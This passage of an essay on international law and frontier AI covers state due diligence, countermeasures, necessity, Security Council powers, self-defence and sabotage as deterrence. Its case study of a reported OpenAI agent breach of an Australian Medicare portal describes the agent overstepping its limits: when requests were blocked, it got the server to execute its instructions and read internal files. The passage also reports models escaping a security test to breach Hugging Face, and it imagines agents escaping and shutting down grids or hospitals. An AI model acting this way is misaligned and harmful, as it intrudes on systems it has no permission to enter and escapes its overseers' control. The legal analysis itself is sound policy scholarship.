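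The Commission's definition fills a gap left by the responsibility to protect, which gives outsiders almost no grounds to object when a government accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing its whole population. If the same accident would also kill people in Mexico and Canada, the definition would count that chance as a risk to them, and the American government would owe them a serious effort to reduce it. This is sensible, because a rule that covered only probable disasters would apply too late to prevent most of them.

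The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission wanted to exclude harm from economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins borrowers abroad, because almost everything a large state does affects someone elsewhere. Fumes and radiation clearly qualify, but software is harder to classify. An agent that opened the valves at a foreign waterworks would probably qualify, because people would drink the affected water. An agent that copied statistics from a foreign server probably would not, nor would a chatbot that misled foreign voters. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen falls somewhere in between, because the deaths would be physical but would result from the developer's activity only through a criminal's choice.

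Before a state authorises an activity on its territory that may affect other states, it must notify them, send them the technical information, and normally wait up to six months for a reply. If they object, it must consult them and look for a solution that balances everyone's interests. If no agreement follows, it may still authorise the activity, provided it takes their interests into account.

The Commission took this position from an older dispute. In the 1950s France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, and return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain claimed that France needed its agreement. In 1957 an arbitral tribunal held that this would give Spain a veto over France's use of its own territory, and that France only had to consult in good faith. The rule is reasonable between neighbours, who each want to build near the border. It is harder to accept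 when the activity might kill people in both countries, because those on the far side would bear the risk without having a vote on it. But giving every affected country a veto would be worse, because a frontier model can affect almost every country, so any one of about 190 governments could stop its release.

Under the articles, a state that was never told about an activity can ask for notice and consultations if it has reasonable grounds to think the activity is dangerous. If asked, the host state should reduce the risk during the consultations and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable time. This temporary suspension is the most severe measure in the articles, and the host state has to order it. The host state may also withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much as it can. Washington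 could apply one of these exceptions to much of what an inspector would want to see at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether the duty covers software

The American government denies that any general duty of due diligence exists. In a UN compilation of national views published in 2021, it wrote that it had found neither the state practice nor the belief among states that they are legally bound, both of which customary law requires. Israel had expressed a similar view about cyberspace in December 2020, when its deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, published the government's position on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. He doubted that a rule from environmental law would carry over to cyberspace, because cyberspace is largely private and decentralised and states mostly help one another there voluntarily. Britain and New Zealand were also unconvinced that a rule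 specific to cyberspace had formed.

These governments could point to a norm that UN members agreed on in 2015, under which states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts against foreign computers. The members called the norm voluntary, which they probably would not have done if they all thought the law already required it.

Two international lawyers, Antonio Coco and Talita Dias, argued in the European Journal of International Law in 2021 that sceptics were wrong to ask for a special rule for cyberspace, because the general rules on cross-border harm, territory and human rights apply to any technology unless states exclude it. Those rules already cover problems as different as mines and smoke. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among the states that accept that due diligence applies to cyber operations.

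The reply is persuasive against Schöndorf but less so against the United States, which doubts the general duty as well as the cyber version. But a state can escape a customary rule by objecting from the time the rule forms, and if this rule goes back to the *Corfu Channel* judgment, the American objection recorded in 2021 came some seventy years late. The United States had also benefited from a similar duty when it won the Trail arbitration.

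Lawyers who have written specifically about AI are cautious. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents. The duty would cover harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals, whether from malfunction or misuse. But the post concedes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that agents can be unpredictable. In *International Law for a Fragile World*, Sergey Sayapin, a law professor in Almaty, argues that due diligence must become a continuous duty to anticipate risks, with compulsory assessments of high-impact AI systems before harm occurs. He presents this as a reform, which suggests that the present duty does not go that far.

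A home state has a fairly clear duty to protect other countries from physical disasters caused by activities on its soil. Its duty to stop a company's software from trespassing on foreign computers is much more doubtful, and the leading home state denies having such a duty.

### Why foreigners' interests should count

Moral arguments might support the duty even where the law is unsettled. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, made an influential one in his 2013 article "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity". He compared earlier states to owners of large, isolated mansions, and modern states to owners of small flats in a crowded tower, where what one family does at home affects everyone else.

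He gave several reasons why states hold their power partly on behalf of others. A state exists so that its people can govern their own lives, but its decisions can prevent people elsewhere, who have an equal claim, from governing theirs. States also owe their authority to a worldwide division of territory that makes sense only if it serves humanity as a whole, and each keeps a share of the earth's resources to itself.

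The duties he drew from this are modest. A government must consider the interests of foreigners whom its decisions affect, listen to them and give them reasons. It may still put its own citizens first, but it should not refuse foreigners something it could provide at no loss to itself. Kratsios, who told the Security Council that Americans' representatives legislate for Americans, could accept much of this. But on these terms he could not easily defend failing to tell another government promptly that an American company's agent has been inside its computers, since telling it would do the United States almost no harm. The argument for foreign inspection of laboratories is weak by comparison, because inspection could expose valuable secrets.

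Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, builds on Benvenisti's theory and calls the result responsibility to humanity. He thinks the duty to protect human rights at home is not enough to deal with new threats to peace, and he wants states to give particular weight to everyone's shared interest in subduing the gravest of them. Luban expects some readers to see a "Trojan horse" that lets the powerful impose their will on the weak, and replies that they misunderstand what the duty requires. His reply is fair as far as the duty goes, but a government that must weigh foreigners' interests has not agreed to let foreigners review how it does so. Anyone who wants to enforce the duty has to justify that separately.

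Robyn Eckersley, an Australian political theorist, did try to justify enforcement. In her 2007 article "Ecological Intervention", she asked whether states might use force inside another country, without its consent, to prevent grave environmental damage. She distinguished three cases: environmental emergencies that cross borders, destruction of nature that also involves serious human rights abuses, and destruction that stays inside one country and harms mainly other species. She thought intervention was easiest to justify in the first. Her example was a nuclear reactor about to explode, as at Chernobyl, in a country whose government would neither act nor accept help. Neighbouring states that intervened would be protecting themselves, as they would against an armed attack.

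One can imagine an AI emergency of that sort, in which agents running in one country's data centres shut down power grids in several others and the host government refuses to let anyone switch off the machines. Eckersley's argument would have some force there, because the harm would be grave, visible and under way. It gives little support to a government that wants to inspect a laboratory because it fears what the next model might do. It also assumes that intervening would not make matters worse, and nobody could assume that if the host were a nuclear power.

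### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the Australian government. OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

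When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials.

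Nobody noticed the Australian intrusion in June for almost eight weeks. OpenAI went looking only because of another break-in, at Hugging Face in July. According to Sibenco, a combination of OpenAI models pursuing the goal of a cybersecurity test had used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and had entered Hugging Face's systems. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* reports that the Hugging Face break-in went undetected for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI then reviewed billions of its agents' earlier test and training runs and found the Australian intrusion on 11 August (TechRadar, *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*).

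OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email about a day and a half later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The email came 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for the first 54 days, then took another 30 to disclose it. In ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), the company explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

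#### What the United States owed

OpenAI is a private company. The law attributes private conduct to a state only in special circumstances, such as when the state directs it, so Australia would have to complain about what the American government failed to do. The Commission's articles do not strictly apply, because reading a few files has no physical consequences, but they are the best available description of what a careful home state does.

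| What the Commission asks of a home state | Equivalent for frontier AI | What happened in the Australian case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise hazardous activities in advance | License tests in which agents can reach outside computers | OpenAI ran the test as an internal evaluation |
| Have someone assess the risk to other countries | Make developers check how well they can contain an agent before it goes online | The agent had live internet access, which OpenAI has since blocked in such tests |
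| Notify affected states of an emergency without delay | Make developers report intrusions at once, and pass the reports on | OpenAI emailed Australia 30 days after finding the intrusion |
| Share information, apart from vital secrets | Give the affected state the record of what the agent did | OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence |
| Consult affected states on prevention | Agree with them on safeguards | Albanese took the matter up with Altman |

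Only the company took any of the steps that the Commission would ask of a government. American law did not fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a Californian agency, not to foreign governments, and it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to controls against unintended hacking, but not to warning foreign governments.

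The American government may not have broken a legal duty. The *Corfu Channel* rule depends on what a state knew, and nothing disclosed so far shows that American officials knew of the intrusion before OpenAI told Australia. Australia's own view of the law, published in 2017, is no stricter. Australia expects a state to take reasonable steps when that state knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory and can stop it. In June Washington could also have argued that nobody foresaw such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in and the disclosures that followed have weakened that defence, so the American government would find a similar intrusion next year much harder to excuse.

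#### What Australia could claim

Australia would have difficulty showing significant harm. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the Medicare system itself had "not been in any way compromised". Albanese said much the same in November. Both were reassuring voters, but an American lawyer would quote their statements to dispute a claim of significant harm.

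Some of the facts are also unsettled. OpenAI's agents had also visited sites belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said those visits appeared entirely normal, but Smalley and Greig list the crime bureau and the Victorian department among the places that the breaches affected. Australia can check its own servers, but the full record of what the agents were trying to do is in California. Under *Corfu Channel*, a court could draw inferences from Australia's lack of access to that record. However, the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia could not bring the claim there without American consent or a treaty that provides for it.

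If Australia could establish a breach, it could ask the United States to stop it, give assurances that it would not happen again, and make reparation, which would probably be an apology and the cost of the investigation. Australia's own neglect would reduce the sum, because its systems failed to detect the intruder and the data was on an old portal. The minister responsible has since asked officials to move the data somewhere safer.

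A claim against the company avoids the question of state responsibility but has its own difficulties. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The case never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran looks at how states have handled such problems with nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, through shared compensation funds and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. In 2006, the International Law Commission adopted similar principles, under which the operator of a hazardous activity should compensate foreign victims without requiring them to prove fault. A home state can accept this kind of compensation more easily than a finding that it broke the law.

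#### What has happened since

In September, Albanese announced that he had complained to Altman, ordered a review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. He announced no claim against the American government. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but the federal police later said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

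On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, and it is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. None of this is law yet, and the government intends to put legislation to parliament in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting rules, and that they set no start date. OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

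Australia may have directed its complaint at OpenAI rather than the United States for diplomatic reasons as much as legal ones. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes existing friction with Washington over Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and other rules for technology firms. A weak claim against the United States would have added to that friction, and OpenAI was ready to give an apology anyway.

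### Notice and monitoring by agreement

An affected state's case under the no-harm rule is strongest when it asks for information. After an incident, it can fairly demand to know what the agent did, how the developer lost control, and whether the same thing could happen again. Before any incident, it can ask how the home state assesses dangers that could cross the border. A refusal would be hard to defend on any of the legal or moral arguments, unless the answer would reveal important secrets.

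States have agreed to duties of this kind before. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing, and the rest of Europe learned of it after workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive particles on their shoes. Five months later governments adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that may affect them. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed on the first day. The convention includes no inspections and no power to close a reactor, which is probably why it was ready so quickly. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the Australian prime minister's department's instructions for the review, mention work on a global approach to common standards for reporting AI incidents. A shared list of official contacts would be a useful start, so that the next warning does not go to a public mailbox.

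Monitoring requires more consent than notification, but some states have consented in advance, as Canada did at Trail. Under the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers, if two members cannot settle a dispute within six months, either can call for a fact-finding commission, and both must then let it enter their territory and inspect the relevant plant. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Australia send neutral experts to inspect OpenAI's containment after a serious incident, without first having to prove that the United States had broken the law. Neither the United States nor China has joined the rivers convention. The notification system that their officials discussed in September 2026 would be closer to the one adopted after Chernobyl.

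## What other states may lawfully do after a refusal

Even when a home state is free to refuse inspectors, other states may respond with measures ranging from a diplomatic snub to armed force. A state has to prove more before it may use a more severe measure, and some measures are open only to certain states.

### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Any state may be unfriendly to another. It can recall its ambassador, cancel a visit, withdraw voluntary aid or stop sharing research, and lawyers call such acts retorsion. In the commentary to its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2007) explains that retorsion is lawful because it breaks no obligation that the acting state owes to its target. The target need not have done anything wrong, and the motive is irrelevant. (These articles, which are separate from those on hazardous activities, never became a treaty either,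 but courts treat much of them as customary law.)

The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure of this sort in 1986. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and banned trade with it. The Court held that none of this broke the customary rule of non-intervention, but that the trade ban breached the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

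After the Medicare intrusion, Australia could have cancelled technology talks with the United States, or left a joint research programme it had not promised to continue, without having to prove that the United States had broken any law. A new tariff on American goods would have been riskier because the two countries have made trade commitments to each other.

Retorsion works best for states that others depend on. Kenya could lawfully end scientific cooperation with the United States, but Kenya would probably lose more than the United States would. The United States could just as lawfully threaten to withdraw aid from a small home state, and the threat might persuade that state to admit inspectors within weeks.

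### Countermeasures by the injured state

A state that has suffered a breach of international law may go further and break one of its own obligations in response. This is called a countermeasure, and it is lawful only if its purpose is to make the other state stop the breach and repair the damage, not to punish it.

Countermeasures are lawful only in response to an earlier breach. A state that takes them because it wrongly believes another has broken the law is itself breaking the law, and the Commission warns that it acts "at its peril". Australia would have to be right that the United States had failed in its duty to prevent harm to other countries, which is doubtful on the facts disclosed so far.

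The target must also be the responsible state. OpenAI is not a state, so Australia would have to withhold something it owes to the United States, such as landing rights for American airlines. The airlines would lose money although they had nothing to do with the intrusion. The Commission accepted such side effects as unavoidable.

The response must be proportionate to the injury and the importance of the rights involved. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast. The United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators allowed this, although it probably cost the French side more, because the dispute also affected a principle behind American air agreements with many other countries.

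The other case concerned the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project, a system of dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build in 1977. Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989, and Czechoslovakia later diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was a disproportionate response because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

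By these standards, an AI agent leaving one small test file on an Australian server would justify only a very limited response. Australia could argue, as the United States did over air routes, that the principle matters more than the damage, since every government has an interest in keeping other countries' AI agents out of its computers. That might justify a somewhat stronger response, but almost certainly not a suspension of air traffic.

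Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must ask the other to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps first, such as freezing assets that the other state could move. It should choose measures that it can reverse, and end them once the other state has complied. The injured state must suspend them if the breach has stopped and a court with binding authority is hearing the dispute. Countermeasures never justify force, violations of fundamental human rights or interference with embassies.

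Countermeasures can achieve little when an intrusion ended months ago. A state can still use them to press for compensation, but the Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly use them just to get an apology from a government that had already stopped the breach and paid. They would be more useful against a government that knows a developer's agents keep entering foreign systems and does nothing to stop them.

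### Help from states that have suffered no harm

A small state may have a good legal case against a large state but nothing to withhold that would put pressure on it. It would need other states to act with it, and governments disagree about whether that is lawful. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, distinguishes two kinds of countermeasure that governments often confuse. In a third-party countermeasure, a state responds to the breach of an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, and does not need an invitation. In a collective countermeasure, the victim asks other states for help, and the breached obligation can be of any kind.

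The Commission's draft of 2000 allowed both to some extent. China wanted the article deleted, arguing that it could become a pretext for power politics, and Cuba and Mexico also opposed it. The Commission dropped the article and left the question open, describing state practice as sparse. One of its examples was Britain's 1998 ban on flights by Yugoslavia's airline during the Kosovo crisis. Britain did not give the year's notice that a treaty required, arguing that President Milošević's human rights record had "forfeited the right" to insist on it. This resembles the reasoning behind conditional sovereignty, applied to a flight ban rather than an invasion.

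Cyberattacks revived the question. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states should be able to take countermeasures in support of a victim. By February 2025 eleven governments, not including the United States or China, had taken a position, and Delerue counts six that clearly support some form of help: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. In the statements Schack quotes, Costa Rica would accept either a breach of an obligation owed to all or a request from the victim as grounds for helping, while Ireland would permit help only "in limited circumstances". Denmark thought joint action might sometimes be lawful but considered the question unsettled.

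Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule is unfair to states with few cyber specialists, and that it makes little sense to let allies use force in self-defence but not join in milder measures. In *Police Your Own*, Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) add that the rule encourages exaggeration, because a state that can get help only against an armed attack has a reason to call an incident an armed attack. They propose allowing collective countermeasures when the state where the harm originates is unwilling or unable to deal with it.

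The point about exaggeration is good, and the proposal would suit an AI incident better than the law of war does. But it would let several states act on one accusation that no court has tested, and a great power could look for a friendly "victim" to invite it in. China's 2001 objection therefore applies to China as much as to any other state.

The most expensive version of this dispute concerns the Russian state assets, worth about $280 billion, that the G7 countries froze the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Buatte (2026), in *From Deep Freeze to Seize*, favours presenting a confiscation as a countermeasure, although confiscation is much harder to reverse than a freeze. According to Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine*, whether uninjured states may take such measures has remained a "vexed" question since 2001. Governments also seldom say which legal ground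 they are using. Chatham House, a London policy institute, identifies the EU's instrument against economic coercion as a rare one that openly relies on countermeasures. New customary law requires evidence that states believe their conduct is lawful, and a government that describes its sanctions only as policy provides none.

Lawyers still disagree about whether reactions to an invasion that 141 states condemned were lawful, so we can't assume that twenty governments may jointly suspend treaties with the United States over the safety of an AI model. The governments would have a stronger argument if each state owed all others a duty to prevent cross-border harm from AI. The International Court of Justice recognized such a duty for the climate in 2025, but no court has done so for AI.

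### Necessity

Countermeasures require a wrongdoer, but a state may sometimes break an obligation to another state that has done nothing wrong, if that is the only way to escape a disaster. This plea, called necessity, might seem well suited to a home state that has taken reasonable care but still hosts a dangerous model. Under Article 25 of the 2001 articles, a state can rely on it only if:

- it is protecting an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril
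- its act is the only way to do so
- the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, or of the international community
- it did not help to cause the situation, and the obligation in question does not itself exclude the plea

Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case because it feared that the dams would damage Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands along the river. The International Court accepted that a country's natural environment can be an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain. It also thought that Hungary could have dealt with them by other means, even if these cost more. The judges added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The state that pleads necessity cannot be the only judge of whether these conditions hold.

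A government that fears the next American model would fail this test. A one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is extremely grave but not certain, and the Commission excluded perils that are "merely apprehended or contingent". It allowed for disagreement among experts, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. Present disagreement about whether AI could escape human control goes well beyond that. The test is sensible for dams, where a mistake wastes money and destroys wetlands. It is harder to defend when a mistake might kill everyone, but relaxing it would let any frightened government break its obligations to any other.

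The plea has a better chance once a disaster has begun. In March 1967 a Liberian oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground outside British territorial waters and spilled oil that threatened the Cornish coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested. Governments then agreed on a convention covering similar accidents.

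A modern equivalent might be AI agents shutting down a country's power grid from a foreign data centre. If the host government refused to act, disabling the machines remotely would somewhat resemble bombing the tanker. But the tanker was in the open sea, while the data centre would be on another state's territory and might also serve that state's hospitals. The victim state would have to show that disconnecting its own grid from the internet wouldn't work, not just that it would be inconvenient. It might also have to pay for the damage it caused, as Hungary accepted in its own case.

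### The Security Council

The Security Council can do much more than any state acting alone. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it may impose sanctions or authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its members decide what counts as a threat, and they can find one even if nobody has broken the law. In September 2014, for example, the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no government had caused it.

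The Council also required all states in 2004 to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could similarly require states to make developers report serious AI incidents, or it could order one home state to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq. UN members promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the home state would have to comply even if it had never agreed to that particular inspection.

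Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The veto therefore protects the five and any smaller home state that one of them chooses to shield, as Russia shielded Syria.

A little-used exception to the veto requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on it under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Britain did not vote in 1947 when the Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the Corfu Channel dispute to the International Court. On paper, the Council could therefore open an investigation into an American AI incident while the United States abstained. But permanent members have largely ignored the rule for decades, and lawyers disagree about whether a state must let the investigators onto its territory. The exception is worth invoking mainly because a government that voted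 in its own case would have to explain why.

The Council has been cautious about AI. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement promising to keep following what AI means for peace and security. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the four states took no position on how to govern AI, and attributed the careful wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing it.

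### Self-defence

The Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists three exceptions: the consent of the state where the force takes place, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may also use force against an imminent attack, though they disagree about how close the attack must be.

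The classic test for using force in self-defence on another state's territory comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In 1837 British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a vessel carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". President Tyler told Congress that his government could allow foreigners to invade its territory to arrest people or destroy property only in the most extreme necessity. An American lawyer could quote Tyler today against a foreign state that proposed to disable a data centre in Virginia.

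#### Whether an AI incident can be an armed attack

Since 1986 the International Court has used an operation's "scale and effects" to decide whether it is an armed attack. The law and cybersecurity researcher Nuno Marques reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States assess cyber operations in much the same way, by asking whether the results resemble those of conventional weapons, such as deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of vital services. The Medicare intrusion had no such results.

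A worse incident would raise a further problem if the developer hadn't intended it. Marques argues that intention should matter less as AI spreads, since nobody may be able to reconstruct why a system acted as it did. He would hold a state responsible for effects it could reasonably have foreseen. That standard is fair for a government that releases its own cyberweapon, but it doesn't make a private company's accident an attack by its home state. The law is also unsettled on whether an unintended act can be an armed attack.

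#### The "unwilling or unable" claim

Some governments say they may use force against an armed group in another state, without that state's consent, if the state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Terranova finds versions of this claim in South Africa's justification for its 1980 operation in Zambia, Israel's for its 1981 attacks in Lebanon and Turkey's for its 1996 operations in Iraq. The United States relied on the claim when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Many states and scholars reject the claim, and the UN Charter does not mention it.

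Lawyers who accept the claim look at whether the host state makes such attacks a crime, investigates them and prosecutes the attackers. The United States would do well on that test because it has laws against hacking and specialists to enforce them. A poor state where a criminal group rents computers to run AI agents would do badly. Terranova therefore predicts that the doctrine will fall hardest on the least developed countries, because they are the least able to stop such attacks. Her main recommendation is to drop the word "unable".

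That would probably harm victims less than it seems. A government that wants to stop an attack but lacks the means can invite foreign experts, and its consent makes their presence lawful. If it rejects all help while the attack continues, it begins to look unwilling. A powerful neighbour could still call a government unwilling because it asked for a day to check the evidence.

### Entering a developer's premises

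An affected state with a valid ground for action might want to use it to read OpenAI's logs. Unfriendly acts would not themselves give it access, though the home state might grant access to end them. Self-defence allows a state to repel an attack, not to audit a company.

Countermeasures look more promising, but they would not justify entering a guarded office against the government's will. Although a state may suspend obligations that it owes to the wrongdoer, and the 2001 articles do not expressly exclude the obligation to respect its territory, officials would have to use or threaten force to enter, and countermeasures may never involve either. The officials would also be gathering evidence, whereas a countermeasure is meant to put pressure on a government that the evidence already shows to be at fault. The measure would be hard to reverse, because they could not return what they had learned.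 The International Court rejected a similar attempt at self-help when it condemned Britain for sweeping the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's permission.

The law is less clear on entry over a network. Many governments accept that a state harmed by an unlawful cyber operation may respond with one that would otherwise be unlawful. Blocking a server from which agents were still attacking might qualify, if the home state were breaking its duty to stop them. Secretly copying the developer's files would not, because that can't put pressure on a government that doesn't know about it.

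Necessity could at most excuse the intrusion. It would not oblige anyone to cooperate, so the home state's police could still remove the inspectors, and the company's engineers would have no duty to answer questions. Only the home state's consent, or a Security Council decision that the state has already promised to obey, can create a duty to cooperate. Inspections of frontier developers need that duty more than most, because outsiders can learn little from rows of computers unless the staff explain what is running on them.

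### Sabotage as deterrence

Some writers expect great powers to act without any of these legal grounds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the principle that a nuclear attack would bring destruction on the attacker too.

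They argue that rivals have a motive to stop any state that races ahead in AI. If that state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others, which may not survive as independent states. They think rivals also have the means to stop it, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and they believe the AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

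#### Lawfulness

A strike on a data centre would be a use of force, and self-defence wouldn't justify it, because a rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack and hardly an imminent one. Israel made a similar self-defence argument when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Threatening such a strike would also be unlawful, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use.

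Covert interference with a rival's computers might not amount to force, but it would still interfere in the rival's affairs. It could be justified as a countermeasure only if the rival had broken international law, and no general rule forbids a country from building the world's most capable AI. A plea of necessity would fail, as Hungary's did, because the peril is uncertain and talks remain possible.

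Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are predicting what frightened states will do, whether or not it is lawful. That may be true, but they also recommend ways to maintain the arrangement, and a government that followed their advice would be planning to break the Charter. The strongest defence is that a threat that works is never carried out. Nuclear deterrence is defended the same way, and the defence has the same weakness, because both depend on a willingness to act if the threat fails.

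#### Proportion

The harm from sabotage depends on what else the target is used for. Commercial data centres may run hospital systems and payments alongside a frontier model, so disabling one could injure people who have no connection with the race. Building data centres far from cities would protect people nearby but not customers elsewhere. Malware can also spread. Marques cites Stuxnet, which was reportedly built to damage specific industrial equipment but travelled well beyond its target. He argues that a state should answer for such spillover because it can foresee it.

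A strike on the territory of a nuclear power could also start a war that kills far more people than the project was likely to. The 2001 commission ruled out force against great powers because of the same danger.

#### Error

Critics of the proposal have focused on whether a rival could tell when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a bid for AI dominance has no single starting point, and a training run for a commercial product may look much the same from outside. Progress can also come from better methods, which satellites cannot photograph. With a low threshold for action, a state would attack harmless projects, but with a high one it might notice a real bid too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the hard problems of deterrence.

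Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas a saboteur would strike first, in peacetime, based on an estimate. The developer could rebuild, spread its computers over more sites, or hide them, which would make it harder to watch. A government that expected sabotage might also hurry to finish first. Patell and Guest's warning that rivals might start a war over a mistaken belief in American dominance applies fully here.

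The recommendation to let rivals see into data centres is the most useful part of the proposal, because it does not depend on sabotage and it reduces the chance of error by letting rivals check what a data centre is doing instead of guessing. But under the law of treaties, an agreement that a state signs because of an unlawful threat of force is void, so inspections that a government accepted under threat of a strike would have no legal basis.

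The proposal also offers nothing to most affected states. Kenya can't credibly threaten an American data centre, and if China did so, it would be acting on its own behalf.

### The same refusal by two home states

Suppose AI agents escape from a private company and shut down hospital computers in a neighbouring state for a day, and patients die. The company's home state knew of earlier escapes and did little. It now refuses to let foreign experts examine the company's systems. The table compares other states' lawful options if the home state were the United States and if it were a small state without a seat on the Security Council.

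| Route | The United States refuses | A small state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly acts | Lawful for any state, though few could make Washington notice | Lawful, and pressure from one large partner may be enough |
| Countermeasures by the victim | Lawful if the victim is right about the breach, but it may have little to withhold | The same conditions, and a large victim must take care to stay in proportion |
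| Countermeasures by other states | Of doubtful legality, though a large group could make them costly | Equally doubtful, with a greater danger of bullying |
| Necessity | A possible excuse for stopping an attack under way, but not for an inspection afterwards | The same, though the state could more easily accept technical help |
| Security Council decision | An American veto would block it | Possible with nine votes, unless a permanent member protects the state; it could then have to admit inspectors |
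| Self-defence | Unavailable once the attack is over, unless another is imminent; force would risk a war with a nuclear power | The same legal limit, but a neighbour is more likely to claim that the state is "unwilling or unable" |
| Threat of a strike or sabotage | A threat of force is unlawful, and only a rival great power could make it credible | Equally unlawful, and easier to carry out |

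## Control at the point of use: market access and foreign regulators

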